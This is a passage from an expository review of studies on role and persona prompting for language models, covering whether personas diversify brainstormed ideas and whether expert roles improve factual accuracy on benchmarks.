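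How closely personas match people depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues found that 97.9% of ideas from ordinary personas were not near-duplicates, again close to the 98.8% for people. But they also used embeddings to measure how far each idea was from the average of all the others. On that scale, GPT-4o scored 6.9 without a role and 8.5 with ordinary personas, while people scored 11.6, so the personas closed only about a third of the gap.

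#### Differences between sessions

The argument depends on where the extra variety comes from. One possible source is knowledge partitioning, in which different sessions draw on different areas of knowledge. To isolate it, Deng and colleagues looked at the first idea from each session, which no earlier idea could have influenced. They repeatedly sampled ten people or ten sessions and counted how many of the 28 categories their first ideas covered.

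Personas changed what the model proposed from its first answer. GPT-4o's first ideas covered 8.71 categories on average without a role, about 14 with ordinary personas, and between 12 and 13 with entrepreneur personas. People's first ideas covered 14.29, too close to the result with ordinary personas to tell the two apart.

An analysis of embeddings gives a similar result for whole sessions. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the ten ideas in each session to find its centre, then measured the distances between centres. The average distance was 0.241 without a role, 0.429 with entrepreneur roles, 0.545 for people and 0.635 with ordinary personas. Differences in vocabulary may account for some of the last figure. This is less of a concern for the first-idea result, which relies on categories.

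#### Narrowing within a session

A session can also lose variety through fixation. To measure this, Deng and colleagues counted the categories covered so far after each idea and fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope is roughly the number of new categories each further idea adds, so a lower slope means more fixation.

The average slope was 1.023 for GPT-4o without a role and 1.020 for people, so a single session was no more repetitive than a single person. The model's lack of variety came mainly from the similarity between sessions, which is the problem roles would have to solve if this view is correct.

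Ordinary personas solved it, but they also narrowed the range of ideas within each session. They lowered the slope to 0.875, or a little over one category fewer across the ten ideas, probably because a session that starts with ballet tends to stay near ballet. The entrepreneurs left the slope almost unchanged. The total still rose with ordinary personas because the differences between sessions more than made up for the narrowing within them. Someone who chooses one interesting role and asks it for 50 ideas would get the narrowing without the variety between sessions.

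#### Randomness and borrowed ideas are not enough

Personas increased the number of combinations much more than sampling more randomly did. Deng and colleagues raised the model's temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, from 1.0 to 1.5, and the number of combinations went from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the output was often garbled. The larger effect of personas suggests that it helps to move the model towards a particular set of ideas instead of just making its default ones less likely.

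Another experiment, from an earlier version of the paper, complicates the phrase "where the search begins", because starting from different people's ideas did not make the later ideas more varied. The researchers gave each session a different person's first idea and asked GPT-4o for nine more. In samples of ten sessions, these later ideas covered 38.16 combinations, compared with 38.22 for the later ideas of ordinary sessions.

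A starting idea and a persona both stay in the context, so that alone can't explain why only the persona works. A more likely explanation is that a request for a new idea gives the model no reason to stay near the old one, so it returns to the ideas it produces most often. A persona comes with an instruction to generate ideas from that person's perspective, which applies to every request in the session. A role therefore acts more like a limit on the whole search than a starting point. In the frother case, pasting in one idea about milk proteins may have less effect than asking for the whole set from a food chemist's perspective.

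### Revising a list before writing it out

If personas make sessions differ more from one another but reduce the variety of ideas within each, they should work better when combined with a method that increases variety within a session. In their second study, Deng and colleagues tested chain-of-thought revision for this purpose. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then wrote each idea out in a sentence.

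The researchers gave people a similar task, which was to write ten short summaries and then revise them. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the comparison used groups of 83. The 830 unrevised human ideas covered 196 combinations. GPT-4o covered 85 without a role, 190 with ordinary personas, and 240 with ordinary personas and revision together.

Revision reduced fixation in the model but not in people, who may have been less willing to rework ten ideas on request. It did little to make the model's sessions differ from one another. Without personas, revision raised the number of categories in ten first ideas only from 8.71 to 9.28, far below the roughly 14 that ordinary personas produced. This supports the claim that personas and revision address different problems, and explains why combining them worked better than using either alone.

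The design doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote its ideas one at a time, while in the second it planned all ten together. Planning ten titles at once might increase variety even if the model never revises them, and the study has no condition that tests this. The version with personas also included an instruction to consider what the persona would value, which is another difference.

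In a follow-up, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to go through the ideas it had already written, one by one, and make them bolder and more distinct. With ordinary personas, the number of combinations rose from 190 to 203, far short of 240. In samples of ten sessions, the number barely changed, from 57.37 to 57.64, and the reduction in fixation was too small to distinguish from chance. Revision therefore seems to work best on short titles, before the model develops them into full ideas. For a brainstorm about frothers, this would mean asking each role for a list of titles and having it replace the similar ones before it describes any of them.

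### What changed with newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies in full with gpt-5.6-sol and Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The table gives the number of combinations covered by up to 990 ideas in each condition; the human figure is 208. The same labelling model assigned the categories throughout.

| Condition | GPT-4o | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 89 | 63 | 68 |
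| Revision only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The main result held. Every model's ideas were least varied without a role and most varied with both ordinary personas and revision. Personas were, if anything, more useful with the newer models, because those models covered fewer combinations without personas.

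Without a role, ten first ideas from separate sessions of gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.22 categories on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o, a much less capable model. Each idea gets three labels, so ten ideas with identical labels would cover three categories. An average of 4.22 therefore means that nearly all the sessions opened with the same sort of product. Ordinary personas raised the average to 13.05, somewhat below the human average of 14.29.

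However, the advantage of ordinary personas over entrepreneurs shrank from 44 combinations with GPT-4o to 26 with gpt-5.6-sol. On the newer model, the entrepreneurs' first ideas covered 12.99 categories, practically the same as with ordinary personas, and both kinds of persona now increased fixation by about the same amount. The entrepreneurs were slightly ahead with both newer models in the average number of labels on which two ideas differ.

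The size of the remaining lead is also less certain than some of the reported statistics make it look. Many of the p-values come from comparing 100 random draws from the same sessions. More draws would make those p-values smaller without adding evidence. A permutation test, which reshuffles whole sessions between the two conditions, gives p = 0.07 for the lead of 26 combinations.

Deng and colleagues suggest that newer models follow persona instructions more closely, so even a list of similar people now produces distinct ideas. They call this speculative. If they are right, choosing roles carefully will matter less as models improve, but using different roles will still matter a great deal.

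### Distance, prestige and relevance

This account implies that people should choose roles that differ widely, and worry less about how eminent or relevant they are. A mechanical engineer, a product designer and a manufacturer of coffee machines are all likely to think of whisks and steam. Replacing two of them with a marine biologist and a stage magician should bring in more kinds of ideas, while describing the engineer as a Nobel laureate should make very little difference.

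The comparison between entrepreneurs and ordinary personas supports this advice, but it does not isolate the effect of distance. The entrepreneurs were famous, worked in one industry, and came with descriptions of what they had built. The entry for the founder of Zwift, for example, describes turning indoor training into multiplayer virtual worlds. Such descriptions could have pulled the model towards existing products. The ordinary personas were anonymous and came from many walks of life, so any of these differences could explain their lead.

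Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Breaking Homogeneity*. They gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, sets of five personas and measured the distances between the personas' embeddings. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can, sets that were further apart tended to produce answers that were further apart (a correlation of 0.40 across 14 ways of choosing the personas). On a collection of open-ended requests, the correlation was 0.55.

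With only 14 points each, these estimates are very imprecise. The 90% interval is −0.19 to 0.78 for the first, which includes no relationship, and 0.12 to 0.81 for the second. A set of matched comparisons is more persuasive. Moon and colleagues replaced personas chosen to represent a population with personas chosen to be as far apart as possible, keeping the pool and the distance measure the same. The answers became more spread out in all six comparisons on both tasks, though part of the increase could still come from differences in wording.

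The same study also measured usefulness, which Deng and colleagues did not. Five random personas barely changed a language model's ratings of how useful the proposed uses were, from 4.30 to 4.28. Moon and colleagues then had a model rewrite personas repeatedly to move them into sparsely populated regions. Choosing the most distant of these raised the diversity score to 2.53, compared with 1.42 for no role and 1.54 for random personas, while usefulness fell to 4.08. That is a small loss for uses of a tin can, but it might be larger for an engineering problem, where an idea has to satisfy many more constraints.

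On that task, a prompt that explained what makes a use creative, with no persona, scored 17.15 for originality, compared with 13.61 for the most distant personas. Combining the two gave 17.65. So a role may be a fairly weak way to ask for originality when the user can describe what an original answer would look like.

#### Cues that are not people

If a role is only a cue, it shouldn't have to describe a person. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested this idea with requests for lists, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times, with or without a random word or sentence in front. For example, they put "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain" before a question about fruits high in vitamin C.

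Adding a random word to requests without a qualifier such as "popular" raised the median number of different answers from 18 to 35 with Gemma3 4b, a small Google model, but only from 16 to 18 with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Longer strings of random words worked no better than one word. Agrawal and Goyal also report a gain from meaningless strings of letters with Gemma, but their figures for these strings are identical to those for words, which may be a copying error.

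These results suggest that a persona works partly by disturbing the prompt, though this is probably not its main effect. Random words had only a small effect on most of the models, and in Deng and colleagues' study the entrepreneurs and the ordinary personas both added text to the prompt but affected GPT-4o differently. Listing actors is also a very different task from generating product ideas, and neither study tested random words and personas on the same task. A brainstorm with 99 random words in place of 99 personas would show how much the person described matters.

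#### Inventors or customers

The task in Deng and colleagues' studies may have favoured ordinary personas because anyone can be a customer for a fitness product, a reason unrelated to regions of knowledge. The personas include a person with multiple sclerosis and a Muslim religious scholar who advises on combining exercise with Islamic principles, and each suggests a different market. GPT-4o could have produced varied ideas by treating the personas as customers instead of drawing on what they knew. The prompt for the second study encouraged this by calling for ideas that suited the persona's "needs and preferences".

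An expert role is usually meant to contribute knowledge about a problem, whereas an ordinary persona, such as the Zumba-loving student, represents a potential customer. A biologist can be both for a milk frother, but a problem in protein design has no obvious equivalent of the student. Ordinary personas may therefore help less in research than in product design. All the experiments by Deng and colleagues concern fitness products, so they can't show whether this is true.

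They also don't include a condition made up of experts from different academic fields. The closest comparison between one field and many is between the entrepreneurs, nearly all of whom work in fitness and wellness, and the ordinary personas. At least a dozen of the 99 ordinary personas are scientists or scholars, including a quantum physicist, a paleontologist and an anthropologist. But the totals combine their ideas with those of personas such as a wrestling announcer, a bride-to-be and a retired accountant, so they don't show how varied the scholars' ideas were on their own.

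## The case that expert roles change style and do not improve accuracy

Sceptics think an expert role mostly changes how a model words its answer, not what the answer says. Suppose someone asks a model at what temperature the proteins in milk begin to lose their shape, and it answers "about 70 °C". Given the role of a food chemist, it might answer that thermal denaturation of the whey proteins begins at around 70 °C, which sounds more expert but gives the same temperature.

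The argument starts from how developers train an assistant. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question about milk the way such text usually continues, which may be with a confused forum post. The label "food chemist" could help that model a lot, because the text that follows such a label tends to be better informed. But developers then train the model further by rewarding correct, helpful answers, so its default answer should already be close to its best, and a role has little left to add. The sentence "You are a physicist" gives the model no information about physics, and the model can comply with it just by changing its vocabulary and tone.

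Questions with known answers can test whether expert roles improve accuracy. If the sceptics are right, accuracy should be roughly the same with an expert role as without one, and it should matter little whether the expert is from the right field. If roles help a model use its knowledge of a field, answers should be more accurate with the right expert than with the wrong one or none. The 2023 gains in mathematics don't settle the question, because they came largely from step-by-step reasoning, which current models use without being given a role.

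### Choosing a role in advance and in hindsight

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a large early test of role prompts in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. A later revision covers nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the newest from 2024. The 2,410 questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The researchers tried 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "boss". Some prompts told the model that it was a lawyer, for example, and others that it was talking to one.

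None of the 162 roles was significantly better overall than no role. Some were worse, such as "ecologist" with Mistral, and none had a measurable effect on two of the Qwen2.5 models. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, produced four more correct answers per thousand, a difference that is statistically significant only because each model gave about 1.5 million answers. Prompts that specified who the model was talking to also did slightly better than prompts that specified who the model was. That is hard to explain if the role supplies expertise, because "you are talking to a lawyer" doesn't attribute any knowledge of law to the model.

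Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best role for each question. They then tried to pick the role in advance, using three methods. In the first, they chose the role whose wording was most similar to the question. In the second, they trained a classifier to recognise the subject, which it did correctly 78.1% of the time, and used the role that had worked best in that subject. In the third, they trained a classifier to predict the successful roles directly. Most of these methods were barely better than choosing a role at random, and with the largest Qwen2.5 model they were worse.

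Such a gap can appear even if roles do nothing at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reliably answers 60% of the questions, reliably misses 20%, and guesses among four options on the remaining 20%. Small accidents of wording decide each guess. Every role will then score about 65%, and so will no role. But someone who has the answer key can search the 162 roles for one that happened to guess right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all of them missed a given question is

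0.75¹⁶² ≈ 6 × 10⁻²¹

so the hindsight score is 80%, which is 15 points above the baseline. Three roles would be enough to raise it to about 72%. None of this helps with the next question, because the winning role won by luck.

Real models vary this much. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, the same 280 science questions three times with an identical prompt and no expert role. On 11.1% of the questions, the model was right in some runs and wrong in others. Its average score was about 72%, and picking the best of the three runs for each question after the answers were scored would have added between 4 and 7 points.

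The gap that Zheng and colleagues found doesn't prove that roles work only by luck, though. A real but hard-to-predict effect would produce the same gap. One could test for such an effect by rewording each question slightly and checking whether the same role does best again.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and logic, totaling 21,575 questions. Some roles were fixed for a whole task, such as "expert in biology". For others, a language model read each question and named a suitable expert at one of three levels of detail, from "history" through "ancient history" to "Minoan civilization".

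Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. For every model, most of these tasks showed no significant difference, so the contrast with the less favourable results of Zheng and colleagues is smaller than the range suggests. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with mid-level experts, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%. Across the models, expert roles improved accuracy or made no difference in history, but lowered it or made no difference in physics and engineering.

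The researchers also gave the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". These lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. At least one of the six colours or twelve names significantly lowered accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Picking the worst colour or name for each task in hindsight makes the harm look more common than it would be for one chosen in advance. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 30 points on a task with hundreds of questions, and names and colours also lowered accuracy on average.

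If a favourite colour can change a score, then a change of a few points under "expert in biology" may have nothing to do with biology. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details helped only the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and made smaller models do worse.

Some evidence suggests that the content of a role matters. On average, experts named for each question raised accuracy significantly, while the gain from fixed experts was too small to distinguish from zero. Each step towards a narrower speciality added 0.8 points. But the model that chose the specialities had already read the question. For one mathematics problem, it named an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", a phrase that may be a useful hint even without the expert role.

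Roles could also lower performance by describing someone who knows less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas with education levels from "uneducated" to graduate. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy tended to rise with the stated level, and averaged over all models, each step up in education added 0.7 points. Models evidently can adjust how much of their knowledge they use. This is consistent with the sceptics' view, since they would expect a model to play a schoolchild more easily than someone who knows more than it has learned.

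### When an expert role makes answers worse

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that a role's effect on an ability depends on when the model learned that ability. A model learns facts in pretraining, from a huge amount of text. Later, when developers train it to follow instructions, it learns tone, format and when to refuse. Since a role is an instruction, it should strengthen what the later training taught, but it may interfere with recalling facts.

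They wrote each role in three lengths, from "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest as a possible explanation that a role shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, and that a longer role does so more strongly. They didn't look inside the models for evidence of this.

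Their other main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised the scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science (by 0.60) and extracting information from text (by 0.65). They lowered the scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (by 0.20) and mathematics (by 0.10). Each category has only ten requests, so the small differences mean little.

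Their examples show that the judge was rewarding format and tone. Asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, one model wrote two plain sentences and scored 7. With the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points to comment on, and scored 9. Hu and colleagues think that in science, too, the role adds no facts but produces the structure the judge expects. In mathematics, Mistral-7B without a role correctly gave the chance that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. With the role of a mathematician, it began by counting "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" that total less than 3, when there is only one.

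They also tested a "Safety Monitor" role on attempts to trick a model into harmful answers. On one set of attacks, the model's refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. This is useful for safety, but it isn't evidence about expertise, because the role describes the desired behaviour in detail and tells the model to look out for harm.

The results for individual models only partly fit the theory. With matched experts, Mistral-7B's average on MT-Bench fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and its writing score fell too. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. On the social science questions it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The role used for those questions was a long description of a helpful assistant, not an expert.

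Loss of knowledge alone would not normally push a score below the level of guessing. The extra text more likely disturbed how Llama chose among the answer letters. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after the question, so the model could not reason first. Removing Llama's default system message without adding a role was enough to lower its score by 4.4 points.

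These results show that roles can hurt small models' accuracy on this kind of test. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the harm may well be smaller for larger models that reason before they answer. Hu and colleagues also trained a switch that turns on role-like behaviour only where it seems to help. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch turned it on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of the safety prompts, and MMLU accuracy stayed at the baseline. This result at least supports their advice to use roles selectively.

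### Whole professional profiles

The sceptical argument is easiest to make about a short role such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician". Kassis tested a public collection of 503 much more detailed professional profiles, with a median length of about 2,500 words. Each profile covers how a profession frames problems, which tools and databases it uses, what usually goes wrong and when a job counts as finished. The bioinformatician's profile, for instance, includes a warning that different versions of the human reference genome are not interchangeable. Such a profile contains some biology, so it could help even if a job title can't.

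Kassis compared five system prompts on nine sets of science questions, using 100 of the profiles and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The sets contained 4,488 questions that the model answered under all five prompts. The table gives the mean accuracy over the nine sets and the cost per answer on the largest set, SuperGPQA.

| System prompt | Mean accuracy (%) | Cost on SuperGPQA (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 72.7 | 0.54 |
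| One-sentence expert role | 72.5 | 0.61 |
| General guide to scientific rigour | 73.0 | 1.22 |
| Profile from an unrelated field | 72.4 | 1.20 |
| Profile from the matching field | 72.1 | 1.27 |

The matching profile scored 0.6 points below the helpful assistant, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, so an average gain of even half a point on these questions is unlikely. Across the nine sets, the profiles cost between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much per successful call, because the model read them each time and wrote longer answers.

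Kassis also tested the model with unrelated expert profiles, such as an earthquake engineer for heart questions, a quantum computing scientist for questions about the nervous system, and a welding engineer for some genetics questions. The model scored 0.3 points higher on average with these than with matching profiles. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions, it scored 66.8% with the baseline prompt, 65.8% with unrelated profiles and 64.5% with matching ones. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between the matching profiles and the other prompts was significant on any question set, so this isn't evidence that unrelated profiles are better. But it's hard to see how the profiles could be drawing out a field's knowledge if the model does as well with an earthquake engineer's profile as with a cardiologist's.

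Other studies also find that the field in the role makes little difference to accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that moving from an unrelated expert to a related one added 0.2 points, as did moving from a related expert to the right one. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the matched expert scored 2.1 points above the average of all twelve roles with Qwen2.5-7B, the same with Mistral-7B, and 2.8 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B. Kassis also cites *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on two difficult question sets, GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, and found no consistent benefit from expert roles.

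Using distant roles in a brainstorm probably reduces a current model's factual accuracy only a little. For example, a model given the role of a marine biologist would probably be almost as accurate about milk frothers as one given the role of a food chemist. The risk is greater with a small model, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest.

Kassis's experiment also nearly produced a false positive. On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, 27.9% of the calls with the short baseline prompt failed because of errors at the company serving the model, compared with 1.2% of the calls with matching profiles. Counting the failures as wrong answers would have given the baseline 54.0% and the profiles 71.6%, an apparent gain of 17.6 points from professional expertise. But calls with the general guide and the unrelated profiles failed just as rarely as those with matching profiles, so the difference in failure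 rates probably came from the length or format of the prompt. When Kassis repeated the failed calls, the advantage almost disappeared.

#### Profiles for a model that uses tools

Answering exam questions is not much like scientific work, so Kassis also gave the model 60 problems from BioMysteryBench. In each one, the model receives biological data without identifying labels and has to analyse it with software to answer a question. The model solved 56.7% of the problems with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician's profile, averaged over three runs. The 95% interval for the difference is −16.7 to −3.3 percentage points.

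The profile seems to have hurt performance mainly by using up time and tokens. Each attempt had a limit of 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, and the model had to process the profile again at every step. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 for the baseline. Among attempts that finished in the first run, the success rate was 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without it. This suggests that a looser budget would have narrowed the gap, but it doesn't prove that the analysis was equally good, because the prompt affects which attempts finish.

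There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of that loss. The difference was zero in one of the three runs, and some attempts may have inherited software that earlier ones had installed. The comparison also didn't test whether an unrelated profile, such as a welding engineer's, would have done the same harm. All of Kassis's results come from one model at a low reasoning setting. On the other hand, Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that makes the profiles, and had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

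#### A recent result in favour of roles

Some recent evidence is positive. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) covers 20 models and seven benchmarks and reports that combining a role with an instruction to reason step by step raised accuracy by 12% to 44%. But that instruction can produce large gains by itself, as it did in the 2023 coin-flip task, where it beat the role of a coin. The gain can be credited to the role only if the role adds accuracy when the model is already reasoning in steps. The paper mentions earlier work in which adding the role of a "helpful mathematician" to step-by-step reasoning did not improve results and sometimes worsened them.

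### Open questions

Defenders of expert roles can fairly reply that most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which list the possible answers, so the model never has to think of one. A food chemist role is supposed to help the model raise something that nobody listed, such as whether a frother will work with oat milk. Both Kassis and Luz de Araujo's team say that their results don't extend to open-ended work.

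Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested the reply on 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a simple role such as "You are an expert economist", and with more detailed roles that a retrieval system picked from a list of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt produced them. The table shows three of the six ratings and the overall average. Its results for detailed roles come from the better of the two retrieval methods.

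| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Simple expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed expert role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers look deeper and less clear but hardly changed their accuracy, which is close to what the sceptics predict. Some of the gain in depth is to be expected, because the detailed roles were written to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing. They also made the answers substantially longer, and judges often favour longer answers. Xiao and colleagues link the gain more to a change in style than to any factual improvement.

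The effect of the roles depended on the kind of question. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the detailed roles scored slightly higher overall than no role, at 4.403 against 4.376. When they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the roles scored lower, at 4.319 against 4.435. The loss on explanations was about four times the gain on advice. The roles scored higher than no role in medicine and psychology and lower in the other four fields. Good medical advice includes warning signs, so answering in a doctor's manner can improve it, while an economist's habit of adding qualifications may only get in the way of someone who wants to understand inflation.

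The strongest support for the defenders comes from *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, an undated study by Olea, Tucker and colleagues of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared prompts with no role, a fixed role ("an incredibly intelligent researcher"), and an expert role that the model invented for each question. They also tried a panel of invented experts who commented on a draft answer. On multiple-choice questions, the invented expert changed GPT-4's score by at most two points on any of the four question sets. With GPT-3.5, it lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 68% to 56%.

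On open questions, the invented expert did better. The table gives GPT-4's average scores out of 10.

| Questions | No role | Fixed researcher role | Invented expert | Panel of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and career advice | 7.22 | 7.42 | 8.12 | 7.52 |
| Brainstorming and creative writing | 6.50 | 6.46 | 7.14 | 6.67 |
| Mixed tasks, many with long answers | 5.69 | 5.27 | 6.49 | 4.80 |
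| Medical research | 8.36 | 8.53 | 8.66 | not tested |

Answer length probably doesn't explain these gains, because the prompts in every condition asked for one or two sentences. Praise for the model's intelligence doesn't explain them either, since the fixed role helped little and sometimes did harm. Olea and colleagues conclude that a suitable expert role helps most where many answers are acceptable, which fits the pattern.

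However, the model wrote a detailed description of each invented expert before answering, and that description may have worked as an outline, as with the physicist in *ExpertPrompting*. The study also drew a separate random sample of questions for each kind of prompt, so some of the differences may arise because some samples were easier than others.

More experts don't necessarily help. With GPT-4 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the panel scored 85%, compared with 92% for no role. Olea and colleagues noticed that one expert sometimes invented information, which the others then accepted and used to change the answer. They attribute the weak results partly to their simple design, which lacked worked examples and voting.

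The scoring of the open questions is also a problem. GPT-4 rated how similar each answer was in meaning to a single reference answer. One question asks for job ideas for a 62-year-old man with few qualifications, and the reference answer recommends driving a truck. A suggestion to train as a piano tuner might be just as good, but it would get a low score because it is different. So the invented experts may have brought GPT-4's answers closer to what people expect, which is useful for advice but nearly the opposite of what someone wants from a brainstorm.

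## Do roles from different fields make a set of ideas more diverse?

Giving a model roles from different fields usually makes its set of ideas more diverse than giving it no role. The advantage often shrinks or disappears when roles are compared with other ways of getting varied ideas from a model, such as having it criticise and revise its own work. A model with roles produces a less diverse set of ideas than a group of people on most measures, and an equally diverse set on a few. When studies seem to contradict one another, it is often because they made different comparisons.

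Most of these studies also use personas that differ in culture, personality or age rather than academic field, so the results are better evidence about variety among roles in general than about variety among fields.

### Proposers and critics from different fields

Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) did use roles from different fields in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, as Feng and colleagues did for the milk frother. They had GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model from OpenAI, propose research ideas on seven topics in AI, including safety, factuality and mathematics. In each session, the model received ten papers on one topic and proposed five ideas. They ran 20 sessions per topic for each of ten set-ups, which produced 700 ideas per set-up and 7,000 in total.

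In the simplest set-up, the model only proposed ideas. In the baseline, it also criticised its own ideas and revised them once. Two other set-ups used roles such as "Physics-AI" and "Psychology-AI". In one, the copy of the model that proposed and revised the ideas took on these roles, and a standard "AI researcher" acted as the critic. In the other, the AI researcher proposed the ideas and the varied roles criticised them. The remaining set-ups didn't use roles from different fields and added either more rounds of self-critique or several critiques at once.

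Ueda and colleagues measured diversity by removing near-duplicates, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the cut-off, and calculating the share of ideas that remained. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare proposals from each set-up with proposals from the baseline, then ranking the proposals by how often they won. The last column of the table gives the set-up's share of the top ten, so 0.50 means that it did as well as the baseline.

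| Set-up | Share of non-duplicates | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.69 | – |
| One round of self-critique (baseline) | 0.77 | – |
| Varied fields for the critic | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Varied fields for the proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Three self-critiques at once | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Two rounds of self-critique | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 |

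Using proposers with roles from different fields produced about 28 more distinct ideas out of 700 than the baseline, though some of the extra ideas may differ from others only in vocabulary. Using critics from different fields produced about seven fewer than the baseline, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Perhaps the AI researcher largely decides what an idea is about in the first draft, and a physicist's comments then change only the details.

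A second round of self-critique increased diversity about as much as varied proposers did, and a third increased it considerably more. But each extra round takes two more calls to the model, while the roles take none. Ueda and colleagues did not try varied proposers with several rounds, so their results don't show whether combining the two would add their gains together.

In the fitness experiments by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary personas increased the diversity of GPT-4o's ideas more than revision did. This may be because every fitness session began with the same request, so there was little to make the sessions differ until a persona was added. Each of Ueda's sessions began with its own random selection of papers, which would already have varied the model's ideas and left less for a role to add. If so, roles will add less diversity in any system that also gives the model varied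 reading.

#### The opposite pattern in quality

GPT-4 ranked ideas slightly above the baseline when the critics were varied and slightly below it when the proposers were varied. A possible reason is that a physicist who reviews an AI proposal may spot a weakness and leave the idea in a familiar form, whereas a physicist who writes the proposal may produce something that looks odd to a judge used to AI research.

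But the difference is small. Varied critics took about 38 or 39 of the 70 places (ten for each of seven topics), and coin tosses would do at least that well about a fifth of the time. Among the top 40 proposals for each topic, the shares were nearly equal, at 0.52 for varied critics and 0.49 for varied proposers. Ueda and colleagues conclude that varied critics make proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 judged which proposal was better overall, and they report no separate score for feasibility.

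No human rated any of the ideas, and language models can be poor substitutes for human judges of creative work. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared three other models' rankings of 2,235 metaphors with ratings by people who didn't know how each metaphor was written. The models agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.87) but poorly with the people (0.31 to 0.38). Two of the three also strongly favoured metaphors that people had written with an AI's suggestions, while the human raters showed no comparably strong preference. GPT-4's preferences may be similar, in which case a proposal could lose for being unusual.

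### Story plots from ten personas

Doshi and Hauser (2024) provide the best-known evidence that AI help makes people's ideas more alike, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked people to write very short stories and let some of them see one plot idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. The stories written with these ideas were rated more creative, but also were more similar to one another.

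Doshi and Hauser report that similarity increased by 10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with up to five. However, on a scale where 100 means identical, the average raw score with one idea rose only from 89.96 to 90.83, or about 1%. The larger percentages must therefore be relative to something narrower than the whole score.

All of the plot ideas came from identical prompts. Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that this had caused the convergence. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, they ran a modified version in which the plots came from ten personas. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the personas by combining traits such as cultural background, thinking style and interests. For example, "Carlos from the Caribbean" loves comedy and technology. The personas did not represent different academic fields, so the experiment tests varied roles but not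 varied expertise.

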